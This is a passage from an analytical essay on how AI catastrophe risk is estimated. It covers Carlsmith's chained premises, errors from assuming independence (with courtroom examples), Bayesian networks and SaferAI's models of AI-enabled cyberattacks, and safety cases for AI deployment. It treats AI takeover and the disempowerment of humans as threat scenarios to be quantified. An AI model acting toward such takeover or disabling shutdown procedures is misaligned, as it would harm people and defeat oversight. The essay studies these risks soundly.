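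This objection applies to charts as well as numbers. Bob could write "the Moon will move" on a chart, but he could not tell from the chart whether the rocket arrives in time. Similarly, a chart can list an AI system's goals, its abilities and the safeguards around it without showing what happens when they interact.

Still, the conclusion is a conjecture, and Kovarik and colleagues leave open whether the question could be split into independent parts with simpler models. Bob could do this by checking where the rocket points, how the Moon moves and how fast the rocket flies. AI risk may be harder to split, because how well a safeguard works depends partly on the system's goals and who might help it.

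### What numbers crowd out

An older objection comes from the law. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, criticised a proposal by Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley to help jurors combine evidence with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In their example, someone has killed a woman with a knife, and a palm print on it resembles her boyfriend's. Such prints occur in one case in a thousand. A juror who already gave a 25% probability that the boyfriend used the knife would move to

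0.25 / (0.25 + 0.001 × 0.75) = 0.997.

Tribe noticed two hidden assumptions. The calculation treats a guilty man as certain to leave a matching print, though he might have worn gloves. It also treats a match with an innocent man as pure coincidence, though the killer might have framed him. If each of these possibilities has a probability of 10%, the result falls to about

0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.101 × 0.75) = 0.75.

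Finkelstein and Fairley had a figure for the rarity of the print but none for how likely a frame-up was, and Tribe suspected this was why they overlooked that possibility. He called the problem the "dwarfing of soft variables" and thought putting numbers on only some of the important factors could cause more mistakes than using no numbers at all. The 99.7% also looks like the probability that the boyfriend committed murder, but it doesn't measure whether he intended to kill.

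Numbers can also draw attention away from the rest of an argument about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Such estimates are shaky, and they do not address whether people would lose control of the AI. Carlsmith's premises are all matters of judgement, so no measured quantity dominates them, but the resulting 5% estimate is much easier to remember than his rough allowance for routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out.

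Tribe himself limited his objection. He opposed the formal use of Bayes' theorem at trial, not mathematical analysis in general, and he used the theorem to expose the mistake. He accepted that professionals with enough time and skill might avoid the distortion. Researchers who study AI risk may be in that position, but a minister who hears only the final percentage is closer to a juror. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, later defended a modest role for probability in court. They argue that using its laws helps people avoid contradicting themselves but is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for judging facts well.

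A chart avoids much of this problem because it can show a possible frame-up as prominently as a palm print, but somebody still has to think of the frame-up. Wigmore's method at least prompts the analyst to ask how else the print could have got onto the knife. Only experiments, such as those with intelligence analysts, can show whether such prompts improve people's conclusions.

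## How dependence between premises changes the result

Carlsmith's critics say that people who multiply the probabilities of premises update too little on the earlier premises being true, but they rarely say how large the resulting error is. Its size depends on how closely the premises are connected, and is easy to calculate in a simple case.

### Three premises with a common cause

Suppose that making AI systems safe is either hard or easy, and that a person gives the hard world a 30% chance and the easy world 70%. An argument for catastrophe has three premises. Each has a probability of 0.9 in the hard world and 0.2 in the easy one, and within either world the premises are independent. Judged alone, each premise has a probability of

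0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

Multiplying 0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 gives 6.9%. But the true probability that all three premises hold is

0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.2187 + 0.0056 = 0.2243, or 22.4%.

| Premise | Credence on its own | Credence given the earlier premises | Running product if treated as independent | True running probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 41% | 66% | 16.8% | 27.1% |
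| 3 | 41% | 83% | 6.9% | 22.4% |

The third column rises because each true premise is evidence that this is the hard world. If the first premise is true, the chance of the hard world goes from 30% to 66%, and if the second is also true, it goes to 90%. The third premise is then probably true as well, because it is likely in the hard world.

Each 41% is correct for its premise taken alone, but the chain rule uses the figures in the third column. A person who moves each later credence only halfway to the right value, to about 54% and 62%, gets 13.6%, which is still too low.

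The gap widens quickly as the argument gets longer. With six premises of this kind, multiplying the separate credences gives 0.5%, while the true probability is 15.9%.

Dependence can also make the true probability lower than the product. Suppose the third premise says people will fail to respond to the danger, and that they take more care in the hard world because the danger is easier to see there. If this premise has a probability of 20% in the hard world and 90% in the easy one, its overall probability is 69%. Multiplying the probabilities of all three premises as if they were independent gives 11.6%, but the true figure is 7.4%. Dependence between Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises could work in either direction. A trillion dollars of damage would suggest that the systems are powerful enough to do much more, but it would also frighten governments into acting. A critic who says Carlsmith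 ignored dependence therefore still has to argue that doing so makes his estimate too low.

### *People v. Collins*

A prosecutor in Los Angeles multiplied the probabilities of connected events in front of a jury. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California explained the error. In June 1964, someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley and took her purse. Brooks saw a young woman with blonde hair running away. John Bass, who lived at the end of the alley, saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache.

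Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, a married couple with a yellow Lincoln. The identification was weak because Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen the driver, and Bass had been unsure about Malcolm at a lineup where Malcolm had no beard.

The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the rule for multiplying the probabilities of independent events, but supplied the numbers himself: 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a woman with blonde hair, 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard, and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Their product is 1 in 12 million. He called his figures conservative and told the jury that the real chance was something like one in a billion. The jury convicted the couple. TIME's *Decisions*, a magazine report on Malcolm's appeal, called it "small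 wonder" that the calculation had persuaded the jurors.

The court ordered a new trial, partly because nobody had shown that the six traits were independent. Many men with beards also have moustaches. Suppose that nine in ten do. Then the chance that a man has both is 9 in 100, while the prosecutor's method gives 1 in 40. This correction alone changes 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 3.3 million, which the jury would probably have found just as persuasive.

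The court's other objections were at least as damaging. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six numbers. The witnesses might have been mistaken, or the driver might have worn a false beard. Even a correct calculation would show only how rare such couples are, but the jury had to decide whether this couple committed the robbery.

On that last point, the court used the prosecutor's own figure to calculate a chance of over 40% that at least one other couple matched the description. The result follows if about 12 million couples could have been there, each with a 1 in 12 million chance of matching. The chance that no couple matches is then about 37%, the chance that exactly one does is also about 37%, and the chance that two or more do is about 26%. Since at least one couple did match, the chance of a second is 0.26/0.63, or about 42%. This number, too, is sensitive to its assumptions.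 Los Angeles had far fewer than 12 million couples, and with 2 million the same calculation gives about 8%.

The court objected to a calculation that had no foundation and that jurors and defence lawyers could hardly be expected to see through, not to mathematics in general. Carlsmith's use of conditional credences formally avoids the prosecutor's mistake, but he would still have made it in substance if he didn't fully account for the conditions when choosing his numbers.

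### What the reviewers' numbers show

Most reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own credences for his six premises. A forum writer who thinks that people usually adjust too little compared these credences for each pair of premises. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs, meaning that reviewers with a higher credence in one premise tended to have a higher credence in the other. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, and independent of the rest, the probability of 13 or more positive correlations would be about 0.4%.

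The writer warns readers to put almost no trust in the 0.4% figure. The 15 correlations can't be independent, because they all come from the same six sets of answers, and the 0.4% is not the probability that the premises are unrelated. The writer also left out one reviewer and filled gaps in Soares's answers by splitting his combined estimates evenly, and wondered whether the calculation would have appeared in the post if it had given the opposite result.

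The sample is tiny, so extreme answers strongly affect the result. One reviewer gave credences of 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5. But the pattern doesn't depend entirely on such answers. The correlation between the two premises, measured in log odds as in the writer's calculation, is about 0.9, and it is still about 0.7 without that reviewer and Soares, who is at the other extreme.

So the reviewers probably did differ in their general pessimism, but that doesn't show that any of them conditioned badly. A reviewer who is certain that the world is hard might give the three premises in the earlier example 90% each and conclude that catastrophe has a probability of 73%. Another who is certain that the world is easy might give them 20% each and get 0.8%. Their answers are perfectly correlated, yet neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic or the conditioning. Each is already certain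 which world this is, so learning that the first premise is true wouldn't change their estimates for the other two.

The correlation does matter to a reader who trusts the two reviewers equally. If the reader averages their answers premise by premise, each premise gets 55%, and the product is about 17%. Averaging their final answers gives the correct result, 37%. The first method is wrong because it still divides the reader's trust equally after the first premise has come true, when the pessimist should have 82% of it.

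To find out whether a person adjusts too little, someone would have to ask them for two credences in a later premise, first with nothing assumed and then assuming the earlier premises are true. If the person agrees that the premises share a cause but gives the same number both times, something is wrong. The reviewers gave only the second kind of credence, so their numbers can't be used for this test.

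The forum writer has a better argument that doesn't rely on the correlations and is close to Soares's point that a person whose early predictions come true probably understood something. Someone who loses money trading Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday, even if the reasons for each trade were unrelated. People find it hard to feel that hesitation when they only imagine the losses. This is a good reason to expect that people adjust too little, but it doesn't show by how much, and the writer admits to having seen no good evidence that multiplying stages usually produces estimates that are too low.

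### Drawing the dependence as a network

A Bayesian network lets a person avoid the hardest of these questions. In the two-worlds example, the diagram has one node for the kind of world, with an arrow to each of the three premises. The person supplies seven numbers: the chance of the hard world, and the chance of each premise in each kind of world. The credences of 66% and 83% follow from these numbers, so the person doesn't have to imagine being surprised twice.

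The network also updates probabilities automatically. If the first premise turns out to be true, the probability that the other two both hold rises to 55%. Treating the premises as independent would leave it at 17%.

For six premises, the same design needs 13 numbers, while a full table of every combination of true and false premises needs 63. The smaller count depends on the assumption that the premises are independent of one another once the kind of world is known. That assumption may be false, because the competence of governments and companies could connect several of Carlsmith's later premises even if everyone knew how hard the technical problem was. Adding competence as a second cause, independent of the first, makes four kinds of world and raises the count to 26 numbers, which one careful person could still manage.

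Such a network is useful even to someone who has little confidence in its numbers. A person can estimate Carlsmith's premises directly, estimate them again for each kind of world, and compare the overall probabilities. If one method gives 5% and the other 15%, the person's beliefs contradict each other, and they can look for the premise responsible. Experiments would be needed to show whether people reason better with such diagrams.

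Engineers use diagrams called *fault trees* to trace a failure back to its possible causes. The diagram marks whether all the causes must occur or one is enough. It can also show that several events share a cause, but only if its author thinks to add that cause. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was the first to apply fault trees on a large scale. In 2017, Barrett and Baum drew one for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. A few years later, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) mapped the hypotheses behind disagreements about AI risk and how those hypotheses bear on one another.

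### Networks for AI-enabled cyberattacks

The most detailed recent networks concern people who use AI to attack computer systems. They show what it takes to fill a network with numbers, though none models an AI takeover. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine of these networks, developed at the risk management organisation SaferAI. Each covers one type of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

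Every model calculates the expected damage per year from four factors: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The researchers broke the chance of success into a chain of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics such as gaining access to a network, moving through it and stealing data. They kept a step only if failing at it would end the attack.

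Experts estimate how likely each step is to succeed, assuming the previous one did. Murray and colleagues argue that assuming only the previous step is enough, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether. That is right if success at one step guarantees success at all the earlier ones. But attackers can take the steps in different orders and repeat some of them, so experts may need to consider more than the previous step.

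The common cause in these networks is the AI's capability, which Murray and colleagues measure by the hardest task it can solve on one of two tests, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Arrows run from the test results to the steps and to the other factors, so a more capable system can make several steps easier at once. The design is the same as in the two-worlds example, with levels of AI capability replacing the hard and easy worlds. The researchers compare three levels: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025 (now well out of date), and AI that can solve every task in both tests.

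#### Where the numbers came from

For attacks without AI, the researchers used crime statistics, reports from security companies and past cases, and asked experts to check the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test of whether such checks work. Before sending one expert a model with twelve probabilities, the researchers falsified three of them and their explanations. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one expert.

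Nobody has statistics for what a future AI would add, so the researchers had to rely on judgement. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to work on one model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For each factor and each level of AI capability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, and made their estimates again. With ten factors and five levels, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each round.

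This was too slow and expensive to repeat for the other eight models, so Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible ones.

A computer combined the estimates by drawing many random samples, each with all its numbers from a single expert. This keeps a pessimist's high estimates together and avoids the error of averaging the experts' estimates separately for each premise.

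#### What the models found

In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 increased expected damage compared with no AI, most of all for phishing by amateurs. AI that could solve every test task increased it further. None of the four factors was the main reason for the increase in every model. For example, AI mostly increased the number of attackers in one type of attack and the chance that each attempt would succeed in another.

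In the other two models, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of 2025 reduced expected damage. This was partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But at least some of the reduction comes from the method. The language model tended to replace lopsided ranges with narrower, more even ones, and trimming a small chance of enormous damage from a range lowers its average even if AI makes no difference.

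The human experts and the language model can be compared directly on the ransomware model, because both made estimates for it. Their probabilities for the steps differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, these differences compounded, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The human estimates also had problems. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without it, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave identical answers for every level of AI capability.

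Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree. Carlsmith gives numbers for the same reason.

The models still leave out some dependence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that the models don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although more people would presumably try if success became more likely. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out very useful, with 200 attackers who each have a 40% chance of success, or barely useful, with 100 who each have a 10% chance. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successful attacks is (80 + 10)/2, or 45. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success, 150 × 0.25, gives only 37.5.

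The models also count each step as either a success or a failure. An attack that gets in but leaves traces counts as a success, though the traces may make later steps harder. Because experts estimated only what was needed for the total, the networks can't be used to work out how success at one step should change the credence in another. They allow less updating than the small network with two worlds.

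#### Starting from the threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes networks for a different purpose, to estimate whether AI has crossed a risk threshold. AI companies have published thresholds at which they would consider a model too dangerous without further safeguards, but many rely on vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift". The paper proposes breaking such a threshold into measurable parts and calculating the probability that AI has crossed it.

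Their example is phishing. The nodes, each with several possible states, include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well filters catch them, and how much the number of attacks has grown. Evidence would come from many sources. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts and well above the 12% for ordinary phishing. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 275,000 five years earlier. The experiment is direct evidence of what AI can do, but the rise in attacks is weaker evidence because it had other possible causes and nobody knows how much of it is due to AI.

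With a finished network of this kind, an analyst could also assume that AI has crossed the threshold and see which causes become more probable, which is not easy to do with a chain of multiplied premises. The analyst could also change one input at a time to find out which safeguard would reduce the risk most.

### What the extra detail costs

The table for each claim in a network grows quickly with the number of causes. If a claim has n true-or-false causes, its table needs 2ⁿ entries, or 8 for three causes and 1,024 for ten. Causes with more than two states require even larger tables. Three causes with four states each make 64 combinations. If the claim also has four states, each combination needs three numbers, for a total of 192, which is more than any expert can estimate thoughtfully for one claim.

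Modellers have shortcuts, and each brings an assumption with it. One is to give every cause a single number, the probability that it would produce the effect alone, and to assume that the causes act separately. If three causes are present and their numbers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of the effect is

1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The formula then needs three numbers instead of eight, but it can't represent two causes that are dangerous only in combination. Modellers usually add a term for causes they haven't thought of. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets that term to zero for simplicity, much as Carlsmith's product leaves out catastrophes that bypass his premises.

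If two quantities seem to move together for unknown reasons, modellers can use a *copula*, a formula that sets how strongly they are linked without changing the probabilities for each one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes copulas among the tools for AI risk. Modellers still have to decide how strong the link is, and SaferAI did not use copulas in its cyber models.

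Most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a workshop of 22 experts, says that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But a model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be connected, and a model with ten has 45. Estimates of these connections may be too uncertain to improve the model. Many participants doubted that more detail was worth adding while the data were so poor.

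They also had no agreed way to choose between fault trees, Bayesian networks and other diagrams, and two groups that model the same danger differently may find it hard to compare results. Changes over time are also hard to model. Attackers and defenders respond to each other, but the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so a modeller has to add a new copy of each node for every round. Most models leave out these responses and describe a single moment.

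Nobody has solved the problem of checking the models, because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare them with. Researchers can test parts of a model. For example, they can run a trial to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the experts' estimate. They can also check how much the conclusion changes when one input changes. Neither method would reveal a common cause that everyone had overlooked. Using language models as the experts adds another worry, because they would be estimating the risks of systems like themselves.

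The workshop's participants largely agreed that the field should build several models with different assumptions and compare them. Two models might give very different estimates of the total damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which may be all that a decision requires. The comparison is reliable only if the models don't share a mistake. If they all treat connected premises as independent, for example, their results would agree but be wrong.

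## How doubt adds up when a claim is split into parts

Someone who has a credence for each premise but doesn't know how the premises depend on one another can still work out limits on the probability that all of them are true. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures and six premises, each true in 90 of the futures and false in the other ten. If all six premises are false in the same ten futures, all six are true in the remaining 90. If no two premises are false in the same future, 60 futures contain a false premise, and all six are true in only 40. The probability that all six are true therefore lies between 40% and 90%. It is 53% if the premises are independent.

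For n premises with credences p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ.

The limits are often too wide to be useful. If Carlsmith's six credences were unconditional, the rule would show only that the chance of all the premises being true is between 0% and 40%. He gets a single figure of 5.1% because each credence is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

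The American philosopher Ernest Adams showed that in a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion (1 minus the credence in it) can't be greater than the sum of the doubts about the premises. Six premises at 99% each therefore guarantee a conclusion at 94% or more, but a hundred such premises guarantee nothing. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, for example, each ticket is 99% likely to lose, but the conclusion that they will all lose is certainly false.

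Adams's rule sets a minimum for the conclusion and no maximum, since a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails.

The probability of a premise containing "if" depends on how the premise is read. Take the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. A sceptic might give the first premise 10% and think that powerful systems, if they arrived, would have a 10% chance of destroying humanity. But in logic textbooks, "if A, then B" usually means "either A is false or B is true". On that reading, the sceptic has to give the second premise 91%, because it is true in every future without powerful AI. Adding the doubts about the two premises, 0.9 and 0.09, still leaves a minimum probability of 1% for the conclusion, the same as 0.1 × 0.1. But reporting 91% would make the sceptic sound convinced that powerful AI would destroy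 humanity. Adams argued that when people say how likely an "if" statement is, they normally mean the conditional probability, here 10%. Carlsmith also asks for conditional probabilities.

### The conjunction problem in law

Courts seem to ignore the way doubts add up when a claim has several parts. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen discussed this puzzle in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), before Allen and Pardo raised it. In his version, a claimant proves two independent elements to a probability of 0.7 each. The claimant wins because each element is more likely than not, even though the probability that both are true is only 0.49. Cohen concluded that legal proof does not work by ordinary probability.

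One reply is that courts should apply the standard to the whole claim, so that this claimant loses. That would be hard on complicated claims, because a claimant would have to prove each element to a probability of about 0.71 if there were two independent elements, and about 0.87 if there were five.

The elements of a real claim are seldom independent. If two elements each have a probability of 0.7, the probability of both can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, and it exceeds one half if the second is at least 72% likely given the first. Many claims whose elements each pass one half therefore also pass it as a whole, though not all do. Cheng and the defenders of relative plausibility avoid the problem in a different way, by comparing the claimant's whole story with its rivals.

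The statistician Philip Dawid argued in *The Difficulty About Conjunction* (1987) that the puzzle looks less strange if one asks how strongly the evidence supports a claim rather than how probable the claim ends up. Suppose each element had a 20% chance of being true before the trial, and separate evidence raises each to 70%. The odds on each element grow by a factor of about 9. The odds on both together rise from 1:24 to 49:51, a factor of about 23. The evidence supports the whole claim more strongly than it supports either part, even though the whole claim is still less likely than not.

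Similarly, a reader may rightly be impressed by the evidence for every premise in an argument about AI risk and still have no reason to think catastrophe more likely than not. But a government can't use either Dawid's measure or a comparison of explanations to decide how much to spend on precautions.

Cohen proposed grading claims by the variety of relevant tests they have survived. A claim that a drug is safe gets a higher grade if it has held up in children and the elderly than if researchers have tested the drug only on healthy adults. Several claims taken together get the grade of the weakest one, so a claimant who proves every element well enough has also proved the whole case well enough.

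Cohen meant these grades to rank claims, not to serve as probabilities. Applied to probabilities, his rule would give Carlsmith's argument 40%, the credence in each of its two weakest premises. That is the upper limit, and it is correct only if the other premises are certain to be true whenever the weakest one is. The rule also makes an argument with fifty premises at 90% as strong as an argument with one premise at 90%. For a claim about what will happen, that can't be right unless the fifty premises are certain to be either all true or all false.

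### Experiments on leaving things out

So far the credences have been fixed, and only the way of combining them has varied. But splitting a claim into parts can also change the credences people give.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. One group saw six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a branch for "all other problems", to which they gave 7.8%. Another group saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given 39% in total. The second group should therefore have given "all other problems" about 47%, but they gave it 14% and spread most of the missing probability among the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much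 was missing. In a further experiment, people gave a branch a higher total when it was split into two.

Other psychologists objected that people might have counted some ignition faults as battery faults rather than forgetting them. That probably accounts for part of the result. It is a less plausible explanation of an experiment that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in *Support Theory* (1994), because the categories were clearer. They asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when accidents and homicide were judged separately.

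Tversky and Koehler explained this by supposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which depends on what comes to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the parts of an event A reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked, so the support they see for it, s(A), goes up even though the event is the same.

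The effect also appears among professionals. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) gave doctors a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. When the doctors saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", they gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. When the list named three more diagnoses, those three and "none of the above" received a combined 69%. But Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing unusual examples of a category could lower the estimate for the whole category, perhaps because people concentrate on the weak examples listed.

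A more detailed list can make estimates more accurate. About 92% of deaths in the statistics had natural causes, so listing those causes moved the students' estimates closer to the truth. Listing the unnatural causes moved their estimates further from the truth, because only about 8% of deaths had such causes.

For AI risk, the theory suggests that listing routes to catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, gradual loss of control and an accident during training, will raise people's estimates of its likelihood. It also suggests that listing more required steps will lower those estimates, for much the same reason. A conjunction is false if any part is false, so each required step added to the argument also adds a way catastrophe might not happen, and readers then think of reasons why that step could fail.

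Suppose the support for catastrophe is 2 and the support for avoiding it is 8, so an author puts the risk at 20%. If the author spells out the ways to avoid catastrophe and the support for avoiding it rises to 14, the estimate falls to 12.5%. If the author instead spells out the routes to catastrophe and the support for catastrophe rises to 5, the estimate rises to 38%. Doing both gives 26%. None of these estimates has to be the true risk, but an author who has itemised only one side has a reason to distrust the result.

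Adding required steps lowers people's estimates only if they judge each step separately and multiply. If they hear the steps as a single story, extra detail can raise their estimates. In 1982, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. The typical answer was 0.14%. Other forecasters gave 0.47% to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations, although this can't be more likely than the break alone. So if someone's intuitive estimate for a whole AI takeover story is higher than the product of their credences in its steps, the error could be in the intuitive estimate.

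### Carlsmith's own rewordings

Carlsmith tested whether the form of his argument had affected his answer. He reduced the six premises to three, then reworded those three to describe survival.

| Catastrophe version (by 2070) | Credence | Survival version | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | It does not. | 35% |
| It is much harder to build safe APS systems than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. | 35% | It is not. | 65% |
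| Dangerous systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. | 20% | They do not. | 80% |

The probabilities in the catastrophe version multiply to 4.6%, and the survival version implies a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Carlsmith also wrote a survival version of all six premises, which gives about 95% as well.

The second premise gets 35% here, compared with 40% in the original, because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. Without such incentives, he expects fewer dangerous systems to look worth deploying. The two figures are consistent if he would give the premise 15% without strong incentives, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35.

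The two totals are slightly inconsistent. If all six premises of the long version are true, so are the three premises of the short version, so the short version should be at least as probable. But the short version comes to 4.6% and the long one to 5.1%. Raising the short version's last credence from 20% to 23% would fix this, and the gap is far smaller than Carlsmith's own uncertainty. The inconsistency does suggest that he chose round numbers that gave about the answer he already had.

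The survival versions are weaker evidence still. Every credence in them is 100% minus the corresponding credence in the catastrophe version, so they repeat the earlier judgements. Even a reader who had not seen the catastrophe versions might give matching answers. In Tversky and Koehler's theory, the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 100%, and estimates change when an author divides one side into more parts. The survival versions negate each premise but keep the same parts.

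Carlsmith found the exercise somewhat helpful as a cross-check, but he doubted it partly because he had become used to thinking in terms of six premises. He thought expanding the argument into many more premises might also be valuable, but did not try it. A stronger test would randomly assign people who have never seen the argument to three premises, six premises, a detailed list of routes to catastrophe or a detailed list of ways to survive. Large differences between the groups' overall probabilities would show how much of an estimate like 5% comes from the format.

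### Safety cases

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use arguments of the same form, called *safety cases*, to support the opposite conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Because safety is now the conclusion, extra premises make safety, rather than catastrophe, look less likely. A developer who wants to release a product may be tempted to use few premises, and a cautious regulator may be tempted to ask for many.

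Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through an example about cyberattacks. The main claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The two supporting claims are that the system would not significantly help attackers with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an *inability argument*, an argument that the system can't do the harm. A developer whose system could do the harm would have to argue that controls prevent it or that the system can be trusted.

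Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method that starts with building the best argument for safety. The next step is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and the last is to judge whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

#### Soundness and defeaters

One claim in the example is that a company would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the AI system offline. This claim rests on three steps: monitoring detects the attack, the company revises its safety case, and an emergency procedure shuts the system down.

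The company could do each step quickly enough and still take more than seven days, because somebody might wait between steps. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires a side-claim, in this case that the steps follow one another without delay. With the side-claim, the conclusion follows by basic logic, and reviewers can see exactly what they have to believe to accept it.

Evidence can't prove a claim in the same way, so Assurance 2.0 asks whether it is weighty enough to treat the claim as true. A high probability after seeing the evidence isn't sufficient, because the claim may have seemed just as probable before. Barrett and colleagues look at how far the evidence moved the probability. A second piece of evidence E₂ adds most if it would be surprising given the first piece E₁ alone, but expected if the claim C is also true:

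P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

A second test that is almost a copy of the first adds little, because everyone expects it to give the same result.

In the example, the company has successfully tested its shutdown procedure, but a challenger raises a defeater, citing evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure. The test may then be weak evidence of what would happen in a real emergency. Until the company answers a doubt like this, the affected claim counts as unsupported under Assurance 2.0, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the main claim about cyber risk. This is much harsher than lowering a probability, and it prevents strong evidence elsewhere from hiding the gap.

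Barrett and colleagues expect developers to argue for their own product, so they want the team to look for defeaters first, then colleagues from outside the team, then outsiders. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer attributed the finding partly to not having set out to confirm that the system was safe.

Some doubts remain. Suppose the company isn't sure its monitoring would notice a new kind of attack within a day. Assurance 2.0 requires it to assess the resulting risk, but the company relies on monitoring because nobody can predict what new attacks will look like. Barrett and colleagues offer no solution to this circularity except to suggest more emphasis on recovering from unforeseen harm.

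#### How much confidence seven components require

For illustration, they give the three steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. If the side-claims are certain, multiplying gives 43% for the seven-day claim. Assurance 2.0 also has a "sum of doubts" method, which is Adams's rule under another name, and it gives

1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3, or 30%.

Adding the doubts is exact only if no two of them can both be justified. Otherwise, 30% is a minimum. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that adding is exact if the doubts are independent.

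With the side-claims included, this fragment has seven components. By either method, 95% confidence in the seven-day claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components. They think supporting one claim with several different arguments is more promising, though a mistake shared by all the arguments would remove much of the benefit.

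A developer can also make the claim less ambitious. It is easier to be confident that the chance of an attack causing more than a stated amount of damage is at most 1% than that the system poses no risk. The 1% is part of the claim, and confidence in the claim is a separate number, just as a forecast's 70% chance of rain is separate from how reliable the forecaster has been.

If a step in a safety case fails, the system may still be harmless for some other reason, so low confidence in the safety case doesn't imply a high probability of disaster. Suppose a critic argues from a chain of premises that the probability of a particular catastrophe is at least 5%, and a safety case for the same system gives a probability of at least 43% that it will be avoided. Both can be correct, in which case the probability of catastrophe is between 5% and 57%. Lohn's belief and plausibility describe the same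 kind of range.

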